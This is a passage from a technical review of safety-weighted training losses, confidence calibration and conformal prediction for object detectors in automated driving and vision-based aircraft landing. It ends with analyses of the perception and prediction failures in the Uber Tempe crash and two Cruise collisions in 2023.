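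The effect depends on what the network already outputs. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the network to raise its raw score for a pedestrian, which it then converts into a probability. (These values are the slopes of the losses, without the constant α.)

| Current probability | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Safety-adapted loss, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
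| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.019 |

When the network assigns a critical pedestrian a confidence of 0.5, the new loss gives a training signal about 40% stronger than ordinary focal loss does. At 0.1, where the network has almost completely missed the pedestrian, the signal is slightly weaker than with focal loss. The new loss therefore shifts the emphasis of training from critical pedestrians the network has barely detected to those it has partly detected.

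The paper tests the loss on nuScenes with two image detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. A pedestrian counts as critical if they are within 20 m and a collision is possible within 1.7 seconds. Only 159 pedestrians in the validation data, about 2%, meet both conditions. The counts below follow from the reported recall:

| Detector | Loss | Critical pedestrians found, of 159 | Precision, all pedestrians |
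|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Focal, γ = 2 | 140 | 78.2% |
| RetinaNet | Focal, γ = 1 | 143 | 83.0% |
| RetinaNet | Safety-adapted | 144 | 77.8% |
| FCOS | Focal, γ = 2 | 146 | 31.6% |
| FCOS | Focal, γ = 1 | 132 | 32.0% |
| FCOS | Safety-adapted | 151 | 32.2% |

The gains over the usual focal loss are four and five pedestrians. Even if the new versions found everyone the old ones had found, neither gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Lowering γ for all pedestrians, without using criticality, worked nearly as well for RetinaNet but gave much worse results for FCOS.

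Basing κ on distance alone gave the same critical recall for both detectors, but RetinaNet's precision fell to 72.1%, which means about a third more false alarms per correct detection than with the combined κ. The paper leaves the study of how dangerous false alarms are to future work.

### A zone where small errors cost nothing

Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, weights places. The starting point is PIXOR, a lidar detector that divides the ground into squares of 40 cm and predicts for each one whether it contains the centre of a car, along with six numbers describing the car's box. Cheng keeps most of the trained network fixed and retrains its last layers for a critical area, in one test 30 m ahead and 15 m to either side. For a square that contains a car, the loss there is:

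loss = max(0, threshold − confidence) + sum over the six numbers of max(0, |prediction − label| − tolerance)

The loss is zero once the confidence passes the threshold and all six numbers are within tolerance. An ordinary loss reaches zero only for a perfect prediction, so it doesn't show when a detector is good enough. Cheng ties the tolerance to the fixed buffer that the planner keeps around each box. With a tolerance of 0.01 for every number, Cheng's formula implies that a box of 4.5 by 1.8 m needs a buffer of about 8 cm at each end and 7 cm on each side to guarantee that the real car fits inside.

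A second version also requires the output to stay within tolerance when the network's internal values change slightly. Both guarantees apply only to the training data, so a detector with zero loss there can still miss cars in new scenes. Cheng's evaluation is preliminary and doesn't measure whether the retrained detector misses fewer cars.

For automated vehicles, Cheng treats reducing false alarms as a performance goal, although the loss still penalises them. For driver assistance, Cheng puts avoiding false alarms ahead of avoiding misses, because the driver can compensate for a miss but needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. A detector can therefore need a different cost matrix depending on the vehicle it is used in.

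### Weighting the near side of a box

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, weight different parts of the same object. Their ego-centric IoU gives each point of the true box a weight that depends on its distance from the vehicle:

weight = (distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α

EC-IoU = weighted overlap / (weighted area of the true box + area of the predicted box − unweighted overlap)

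When α is 0, EC-IoU is the same as ordinary IoU. Suppose a car 4 m long and 2 m wide is centred 10 m ahead, and the detector places a box of the right size 1 m too near or too far. IoU is 0.60 in both cases. With α at 4, EC-IoU is 0.72 for the nearer box and 0.47 for the farther one. At 40 m, the values are 0.63 and 0.57, because the two ends of the car are then at nearly the same relative distance.

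The training loss is 1 − EC-IoU, plus an optional term that aids training. EC-IoU reaches 1 only for an exact match, so a network can't minimise the loss by placing every box directly in front of the vehicle. Liao and colleagues' 2022 loss guarded against this by combining safety with an accuracy term. EC-IoU does not give near objects more weight than distant ones, since the centre of every box has a weight of 1. It also acts on the position and shape of boxes, so it doesn't directly train the network to find more objects.

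In their first test on real images, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned PGD, a camera detector, on KITTI with either ordinary IoU or EC-IoU as the loss, and reported the best of ten runs. The mAP, with boxes matched by EC-IoU, rose from 7.23 to 9.36 with the ordinary loss and to 10.07 with the EC-IoU loss. Three quarters of the improvement came from fine-tuning with any overlap loss. For pedestrians, the EC-IoU loss lowered the AP from 5.59 to 5.26. Liao and colleagues suspect this happened because pedestrians are small and there are few of them in the data.

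In their 2026 experiments on nuScenes, Liao and colleagues trained PGD and another camera detector, PETR, for 12 epochs (passes through the data), then for six more with either the original loss or EC-IoU. They averaged three runs per setting. With α at 4, PGD's mAP rose from 46.9 to 47.6, and NDS-USC, the score that also penalises boxes placed too far away, rose from 64.2 to 65.4. PETR's NDS rose from 52.1 to 52.5 and its NDS-USC from 64.1 to 64.8. In these cases developers would not have to trade accuracy for safety. But the gains are small, and this time no version used ordinary IoU as the loss, so it is unclear how much the extra weight on the near side contributed.

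### What SparseDrive's collision rate measures

SparseDrive is an end-to-end driving model that learns detection, mapping, prediction and planning together. Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to its detection loss and left everything else unchanged. The results are averages over ten training runs:

| | Original loss | EC-IoU added, α = 2 | EC-IoU added, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDS | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
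| EC-IoU | 42.46% | 43.15% | 43.25% |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |

A developer who chose by NDS would reject the version with the lowest collision rate, 30% below the original's. These collisions are hypothetical. Liao and colleagues use the evaluation from *SparseDrive* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which lays the planned path over the recorded scene and checks whether the vehicle's box overlaps another object's. According to *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), such tests cover three seconds in half-second steps.

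This test is open-loop, meaning that other road users do not react and each plan starts from where the human driver had brought the car, so a late decision to brake never puts the car in a worse position for the next plan. The improvement is evidence of better short-term plans, but it doesn't mean 30% fewer crashes. A collision rate near 0.1% also reveals little about emergencies, since SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of dangerous scenes in simulator tests by Theocharous and colleagues before extra training.

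The two rates also amount to only about seven and five colliding plans per run, since the nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 samples. Liao and colleagues don't report how much the ten runs varied. Sun and colleagues had published a rate of 0.08% for the small version of SparseDrive, whose NDS of 52.5 matches the baseline here, so the model with EC-IoU does about as well as the original did in its first publication. Comparing ten runs with ten runs is still fairer than comparing results across papers, and both versions with EC-IoU had a lower rate than the original, which suggests a real effect. But again, no version used ordinary IoU as the loss, so the extra weight on the near side may not be the cause.

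Sun and colleagues acknowledge that open-loop evaluation doesn't fully represent a model's performance. *SparseWorld* (2026) runs planners built on SparseDrive in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, so researchers could test EC-IoU there.

### Why weights can lose their effect

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights and the number of images classified as dogs were no longer clearly related. They found the same pattern with a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing.

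The explanation begins with the size of modern networks. If a network can classify every training example correctly, it doesn't have to sacrifice one class for the other. It can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. For an example that the network classifies correctly by a margin z, cross-entropy is roughly e^(−z), and a weight of 256 changes this to:

256 × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 5.5))

The weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5. The margins grow as training continues, so this fixed reduction matters less and less.

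*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves a version of this for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the weights change how fast the model learns but not the boundary it reaches. If the classes overlap, the weights still affect the final boundary. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the weights' loss of influence to the exponential shape of cross-entropy, not the size of the network. With a loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is the margin, a weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so its influence lasts. In the paper's experiments, such losses beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

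Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the two rare digits apart only after 183 steps. With the weighted loss, it was making balanced progress on all four digits by step 70. Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large parameters also restores some of the effect, but the influence of a safety weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, a setting unrelated to safety.

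These studies concern classification, and it isn't certain how far they apply to detectors. The safety-weighted detectors trained for only about four to ten epochs with the new losses, so the weights probably still had an influence. A developer who trains for longer or switches to a larger network can't assume that the same weight will have the same effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models respond less to weights. EC-IoU has a related limit because its optimum is the same as that of ordinary IoU, so a network that reproduced every training box exactly would learn nothing more from it.

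### What large weights cost

A large weight makes training depend on fewer examples. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The validation data for the safety-adapted loss contain 7,681 pedestrians, 159 of them critical. If a training set had the same mix and each critical pedestrian had a weight of 10, its effective size would be about 3,500. With a weight of 100, it would be about 340, and a second training run on new data could produce a noticeably different detector. One wrong label on a critical pedestrian would also count 100 times. Such errors occur in the data used for the safety-adapted loss, where boxes that belonged to side cameras appeared in the front camera's images and had to be removed.

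Weighting misses more heavily also produces more false alarms. If a miss is weighted 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, the network's output passes 0.5 once the true probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 26, or 3.8%. At that probability, the detector raises 25 false alarms for every miss it avoids. This trade-off is right if the cost matrix is right, but if needless braking at that spot is more dangerous than the matrix assumes, training will build the error into the network.

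Weighting also distorts confidence scores. The network that outputs 0.74 for a spot with a 10% chance of a pedestrian is minimizing its loss correctly, but a planner that treats 0.74 as a probability will overestimate the chance that a pedestrian is there. If the weight is a single known number, engineers can convert the output back to a probability. This is harder if the weight varies with each pedestrian's speed and distance, because the detector has only estimates of those on the road.

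Finally, a weight makes some errors count more in training, but it doesn't limit how often they occur. Giving critical pedestrians ten times the weight doesn't make misses ten times rarer, and no formula converts a weight into misses per hour. The better of the two detectors trained with the safety-adapted loss still missed 8 of the 159 critical pedestrians. Developers would still have to measure how long such misses last and how often encounters with critical pedestrians happen.

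### Alternatives to changing the loss

Lowering the confidence threshold also reduces misses but adds false alarms, and it needs no retraining. For the network in the first example, a threshold of 1 in 26 on the unweighted output gives the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5 on the weighted output. Engineers can change the threshold later, or use a lower one near the vehicle's path. A lower threshold can't recover an object for which the detector produces no box, or correct a misplaced box. A weighted loss might do either, so a fair test would compare a detector trained with that loss to an ordinary detector whose threshold gives the same number of false alarms.

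Collecting more dangerous examples adds information that weighting existing ones does not. In theory, giving an image a weight of ten is the same as copying it ten times, and the network would learn more from images of ten different children stepping out from behind vans. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of one class from the training data had a lasting effect on the network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it. However, data are expensive, and some kinds of object remain hard to detect even with many examples, as the poor results for wheelchairs in Argoverse 2 show.

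A third option is to apply a fixed rule after detection. PIXOR can produce up to 20 overlapping boxes for one car, and the usual procedure keeps only the most confident. Cheng instead draws one box around them all, which covers the car if any of the original boxes did. On KITTI, this could make a box 60% wider and 30% longer. A parked car 1.8 m wide would then get a box almost 2.9 m wide, and the planner might stop the vehicle in a street it could safely drive through.

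Rules are easier to inspect than a network's parameters, but they need testing too. SparseDrive proposes several paths and rejects any that it predicts will end in a collision. In Sun and colleagues' open-loop test, this rule alone reduced the collision rate from 0.12% to 0.08%, about as much as EC-IoU did in the later experiment. They also tested a rule from UniAD, an earlier end-to-end model, that adjusts the finished path to avoid detected objects, and found that it raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.25% to 0.61%.

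## Calibrated confidence compared with accuracy

A planner often has to act on uncertain detections, and the right action depends on how uncertain they are. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 contain a real object. Safety-weighted losses distort this match, and ordinary training doesn't ensure it. AP can't reveal miscalibration because it uses confidences only to rank detections.

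### When to brake

Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead with probability p. Braking for nobody has a cost of C_F, driving on towards a real pedestrian has a cost of C_M, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C_F, and the expected cost of driving on is p × C_M. The two are equal at:

p = C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The planner should brake above this threshold. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as needless braking, the threshold is 0.01. A ratio of this order is plausible. If one in 100 needless hard brakings causes a severe injury, as in the earlier rear-end example, and half of the pedestrians the car fails to brake for are severely injured, the threshold is about 0.02.

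Suppose the detector gives a confidence of 0.005 to a kind of shape that is a pedestrian 5% of the time. The planner drives on, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, when braking would have had an expected loss of 0.95. Correcting the confidence would therefore reduce the average loss by 4. A more accurate detector that could tell whether the shape was a pedestrian in one in ten of these cases would reduce it by about 0.5.

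The opposite error adds much less expected loss. If the detector gives a confidence of 0.05 when the true frequency is 0.005, the car brakes, with an expected loss of 0.995, when driving on would have had an expected loss of 0.495.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) uses the same rule to decide which of a camera detector's boxes to keep. The setting λ is the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss, and the system keeps a box if its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ at 99, the threshold is again 0.01.

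One detector may also serve several functions for which errors do different amounts of harm. Haltakov (2021), in *Is My Model Performing Well?*, describes this problem at BMW, where a red-light warning and automatic braking at red lights had conflicting requirements. If the harm is rated 99 for a missed red light in both functions, 1 for a needless warning and 33 for needless braking, the warning should trigger when the probability of a red light exceeds 0.01, and the braking when it exceeds 0.25. A detector that reports only whether it found a red light can suit at most one of the two functions, so Haltakov recommends passing on calibrated probabilities and letting each function set its own threshold.

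The rule minimises expected loss, but it doesn't limit how often the car hits someone. A car that passed 100 spots an hour, each with a 0.9% chance of a pedestrian in its path, would fail to brake for nearly one pedestrian an hour. Engineers still need to compare the rate of misses with the safety target.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with how often its predictions were right. The usual version for detectors, D-ECE, uses precision:

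D-ECE = sum over bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |average confidence − precision|

For 1,000 detections in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Average confidence | Detections | Real objects | Precision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.045 = 0.009 |
| 0.30 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0 |

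The D-ECE is 0.039. Most of it comes from the middle row, where the error doesn't affect braking at a threshold of 0.01, since the car should brake at both 0.20 and 0.30. The first row contributes less than a quarter, although this is where the car would fail to brake for ten real objects. D-ECE therefore shares AP's weakness of not accounting for the consequences of an error.

Many evaluations would leave out the first row. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, report that the most common procedure discards all detections with a confidence below 0.3. The cut-off also affects how detectors rank. In their comparison of five detectors, the one with the worst D-ECE at a cut-off of 0.3 had the best at 0.7.

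A perfect D-ECE doesn't make a detector useful. Suppose 5% of the spots a car passes contain a pedestrian, and the car brakes when the detector's confidence exceeds 0.01. A detector that reports 0.05 everywhere is perfectly calibrated, but it makes the car brake at every spot, unnecessarily at 95% of them. Another detector reports 0.5 at a tenth of the spots, where half contain a pedestrian, and 0 at the rest, where none do. It is equally well calibrated, but the car brakes unnecessarily at only 5% of all spots. AP would show this difference, so developers need to measure both D-ECE and AP.

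### Why detection is harder to calibrate than classification

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a detector's box can be partly right. Kuzucu and colleagues show a picture of two cars whose predicted boxes overlap the true ones with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. If a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the second box counts as a false alarm, and D-ECE is lowest when the detector gives it zero confidence, even though the box overlaps a real car.

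Localisation-aware ECE (LaECE) compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the matched boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues also propose a version without the 0.5 limit, in which the ideal confidence for the second car is 0.48. A confidence defined this way gives more information about the quality of the box, but it is no longer the probability that the braking rule requires. It would be better to give the planner two numbers, one for whether the object exists and one for how uncertain its position is.

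Missed objects are a more serious difficulty because recalibration can't help with them. They have no confidence to calibrate, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. Taylor and colleagues' detector missed 11–18% of the objects even though they kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001.

A planner also needs to know how likely it is that the road ahead is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that detectors don't provide this probability and uses confidence scores as a substitute. Recalibrating the scores for test regions of one size reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.99 to 0.002, but for regions of other sizes the error was about as high as before recalibration.

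### Measurements of detector calibration

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera detector and a lidar detector of similar design on nuScenes. It calculated LaECE using a score based on the distance between box centres instead of IoU.

| | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 38.3% | 54.5% |
| LaECE, uncorrected | 27.2% | 17.4% |
| D-ECE, uncorrected | 8.6% | 15.5% |
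| D-ECE, one correction for all classes | 7.5% | 9.9% |
| D-ECE, separate correction for each class | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| D-ECE, separate corrections, corrupted sensor data | 7.4% | 7.1% |

The lidar detector is more accurate, but its D-ECE is almost twice the camera detector's. The camera detector has the higher LaECE, probably because it places its boxes less accurately. *Beyond Classification* (2023) had already found two detectors with the same AP for medium-sized objects but different calibration errors, so a developer can't infer either measure from the other.

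Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried a deep ensemble, a common way to estimate uncertainty by combining several separately trained copies of a network. With six copies, D-ECE was 9.1% for cameras and 16.0% for lidar, slightly worse than for a single network. All these results are averages over confidence cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60, so they don't measure calibration near 0.01, where a planner like the one in the first example decides whether to brake.

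### Correcting the confidences

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Engineers run the trained detector on labelled data that it hasn't seen and convert each confidence p into a raw score, z = ln[p/(1 − p)]. They divide the score by a constant T, the temperature, and convert it back:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

They choose the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled data, then apply it to every new detection. A temperature above 1 moves all confidences towards 0.5. With T at 1.8, a confidence of 0.005 becomes 0.05, which would fix the braking example. But 0.90 becomes 0.77, so if the detector was right 90% of the time at 0.90, the correction has left that confidence worse calibrated.

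Temperature scaling can't increase cross-entropy on the data that engineers used to choose T, because they could have kept T = 1, which leaves the confidences unchanged. Dividing by a single T also preserves the order of the detections, and therefore AP. But the corrected confidences aren't guaranteed to match the true frequencies.

The corrections in the table use isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the observed frequencies instead of a fixed formula. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that its ECE approaches zero as the amount of fresh data grows. The proven upper bound on this error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/6) for n examples, so halving the bound takes at least 64 times as much data, though the actual error may fall faster.

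Both methods assume that new data resemble the data used to fit the correction. Kuzucu and colleagues tested a detector on COCO images, where its uncorrected D-ECE was 12.8%. Isotonic regression reduced this to 1.3% when they fitted it on other COCO images, but fitting it on a different dataset raised the error to 14.2%. Beemelmanns and colleagues tried to solve this by adjusting the correction when an object looks unlike the network's training data. On corrupted sensor data, this lowered D-ECE only from 7.4% to 7.2% for cameras and from 7.1% to 6.9% for lidar. It helped more when they fitted the camera detector's correction in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where D-ECE fell from 5.1% to 3.6%.

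Taylor and colleagues' detector had an ECE of only 0.11 percentage points on ordinary driving images. In fog, however, boxes that it gave a probability near 9.1% contained real objects 17% of the time. A user who accepts ten false alarms per avoided miss would set the threshold at 9.1%, so the detector probably discarded some boxes just below it that this user would have wanted to keep.

Calibration can also fail on a subset of objects when conditions haven't changed. Suppose a detector reports a probability of 0.008 for a group of doubtful shapes, and 0.8% of them are pedestrians. The true rate could be 0.4% for nine tenths of the shapes and 4.4% for the rest, which are child-sized. The detector would be right on average, but the planner would drive on in every case when it should brake for the child-sized shapes. In the nuScenes results, separate corrections for each class greatly reduced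 this kind of error between classes, but they can't remove it within a class that combines children and adults.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a stronger guarantee by adding a margin to each prediction. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) applies it to a camera system for landing aircraft. The system crops the image around the detected runway and then locates the runway's corners, so the bounding box has to contain the whole runway. One detector had an mAP of 96.9% under the usual matching rule, but 0.8% when a match also required the box to contain the whole runway.

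The method has four steps:

1. Run the detector on n labelled images from outside the training data.
2. For each side of the box, record how many pixels the real runway extends beyond it, with a negative number if the runway ends inside the box.
3. Sort the n values for each side and take the one at position (1 − α/4) × (n + 1), rounded up. Here α is the tolerable failure rate, which the method divides equally among the four sides.
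4. Move each side of every new box outwards by that side's value.

With 999 images and α at 0.3, for example, the margin for each side is the 925th smallest value. The guarantee is:

P(the enlarged box contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α

This holds however poor the detector is, as long as the new image and the labelled ones are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same conditions in random order. It doesn't cover runways that the detector misses, because there is no box to enlarge. With α at 0.3, between 74% and 77% of the enlarged boxes contained the runway. Margins averaging 9 pixels raised the stricter mAP to 57% for the detector that had scored 0.8%.

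A failure rate of 30% is far too high for landing an aircraft. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 0.1% takes at least 3,999 labelled images, because with fewer, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list. Guaranteeing one in a million takes about 4 million images, so conformal prediction still needs a lot of data when errors must be rare.

The guarantee is also an average over all images. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that the method can't give a guaranteed interval for a particular input. If a tenth of landings are at night, a system's intervals could contain the runway in 95.6% of daytime images and 40% of night images and still meet a 90% guarantee.

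Conformal risk control applies the same idea to misses. Engineers choose the highest confidence threshold that satisfies:

n/(n + 1) × average share of objects missed + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected share of missed objects in a new image from the same conditions is then at most α. Taylor and colleagues set α at 20%. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night conditions reduced misses to at most 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, which would make the detector nearly useless to a planner. Like recall, this guarantee gives every object the same weight. Engineers could restrict it to objects in the car's path, but they would need enough labelled examples of such objects in every condition.

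### Error bounds for landing by camera

Satellite navigation in aircraft uses a protection level, a bound that the position error should exceed only with a very small probability, even if a faulty measurement goes undetected. The system compares this bound with an alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the manoeuvre. If the protection level is higher, the system reports that it is unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments.

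*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to landing by camera. A neural network locates known points on the runway, such as its corners, and outputs an uncertainty for each. Software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation, which together have six unknowns. Each point provides two measurements, so four corners leave two spare measurements for checking whether the points agree, while twenty points leave 34.

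The protection level is the largest position error that a fault could cause while still having a realistic chance of passing this check, plus a multiple of the ordinary error's standard deviation. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues simulated an aircraft 1 km from the runway, with an uncertainty of one pixel per coordinate and a tolerable risk of 1 in 100,000. The protection level along the runway was over 400 m with four corners and about 32 m with 20 points.

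Both parts of the protection level are proportional to the network's reported uncertainty. If the true pixel errors were 30% larger than reported, the protection level should be about 42 m instead of 32 m. With an alert limit of 40 m, the system would then report that it was available when it shouldn't. The consistency check would usually detect errors twice as large, but it could easily miss a 30% increase. Accuracy still matters, because halving the pixel errors would halve the protection level and make the system available more often.

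The calculation also assumes that each point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. No measurements from neural networks support this figure, and low sun could shift several points at once. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require limiting the real fault rate and checking the calibration.

Calibration also matters when a landing system combines a camera with other sensors, because each sensor's stated uncertainty determines how much weight it gets. If the camera's stated uncertainty is too low, its estimates could outweigh those of a more accurate instrument. For this reason, *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) treats calibrated uncertainty as a functional requirement of its landing system.

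### Predicting collisions

End-to-end driving models need a different kind of confidence estimate, one that reflects whether the planned path is safe. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor to predict this from a driving model's internal values and its forecasts for other road users. In tests on nuScenes recordings, they counted a planned path as a collision if it came within 1 m of another road user.

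For four driving models, the monitor's AUC was between 90.3% and 90.8%, but when Xiong and colleagues allowed one false alarm every two minutes, it caught only 34–54% of the collision episodes. To catch 71–84%, it had to raise a false alarm every 30 seconds.

The AUC doesn't show this because it averages the share of collisions caught over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. A monitor that caught nothing until it raised false alarms on 1% of safe frames, and caught everything beyond that, would have an AUC of 99%. At two frames per second, 1% is about 70 frames an hour, so the monitor would be useless to anyone who could accept only a few false alarms an hour. Xiong and colleagues point out that they couldn't measure performance at one false alarm per hour because their test data contain only 50 minutes of driving.

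The monitor was more successful in simulated emergencies. When Xiong and colleagues let it trigger a full stop for the driving model UniAD, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. A simple rule that compared UniAD's planned path with its forecasts for other road users reduced the rate to 33.3%. Every scenario was dangerous, though, so the test doesn't show how often the car would stop needlessly in ordinary traffic.

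Xiong and colleagues chose the braking threshold that maximised the share of collisions caught minus the share of false alarms. Because about half of the simulated frames led to a collision, this choice treats a missed collision and a needless stop as roughly equally bad. If a missed collision is given a weight of 99 and a needless stop a weight of 1, the car should brake at much lower risk scores. Collisions are also far rarer in ordinary traffic, where the same score would probably correspond to a lower risk. Engineers would therefore have to recalibrate the monitor on ordinary driving before they could use such weights to set a threshold.

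## What crashes and recalls show about perception errors

In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, two Cruise collisions in 2023 and at least two of Waymo's recalls, the vehicle detected the object but still hit it, or drove past it when it should have waited. The software had misclassified the object, lost track of it, or misjudged what it would do or how much damage hitting it would cause.

### The Tempe crash

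On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat. The most detailed public account is the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

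The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away. The system kept detecting her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
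| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It predicted that objects classified as "other" would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Neither prediction fits a person walking across the road, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Piazzoni and colleagues later simulated a similar loss of tracking.

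The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added the delay for fear that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard, and the operator could take over. By the time it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The design ruled out braking hard just to soften an impact, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

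The earlier prediction errors probably mattered more than the delay. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just in time. Starting to brake at 1.2 seconds, within the same limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 50–55 km/h.

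An averaged detection score would barely have shown the problem. If detections count as correct regardless of class, the system detected the woman every time. If the class must also be right, 5.6 seconds sampled at two frames per second would add 11 missed pedestrians, lowering recall by less than 0.03 percentage points in a test set with 40,000 pedestrians. Counting how often each tracked object changes class would have been more informative.

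After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting her. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so its simulation doesn't test whether its detector would have recognised a woman with a bicycle at night.

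The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The official cause is therefore operational, even though a correct prediction of the pedestrian's path could have prevented the crash.

### Cruise's bus and pedestrian collisions

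On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco drove into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the taxi had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software treated the hidden front as still moving and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the taxi braked too late.

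This was a prediction error, and it lasted at most a few seconds. A detector that correctly reported the visible part of the bus would have received a perfect score in every frame. The software relied on past observations for too long, the opposite of the Tempe failure, in which the software discarded an object's past too readily. Cruise traced the problem to a January software release and updated all 300 affected systems two days after the collision.

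The second case, on 2 October 2023, involved several different errors. A human driver in the lane next to a Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, one of them a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

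The taxi began tracking the woman 38 seconds before hitting her. It dropped the track 2.0 seconds before impact, about 0.9 seconds after the other car had struck her, and then recognised her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided any contact, but the taxi, which was treating her as an unidentified obstacle rather than a tracked pedestrian, sent its braking command about half a second later.

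The software classified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over. The vehicle started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and came to rest seven seconds later. One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

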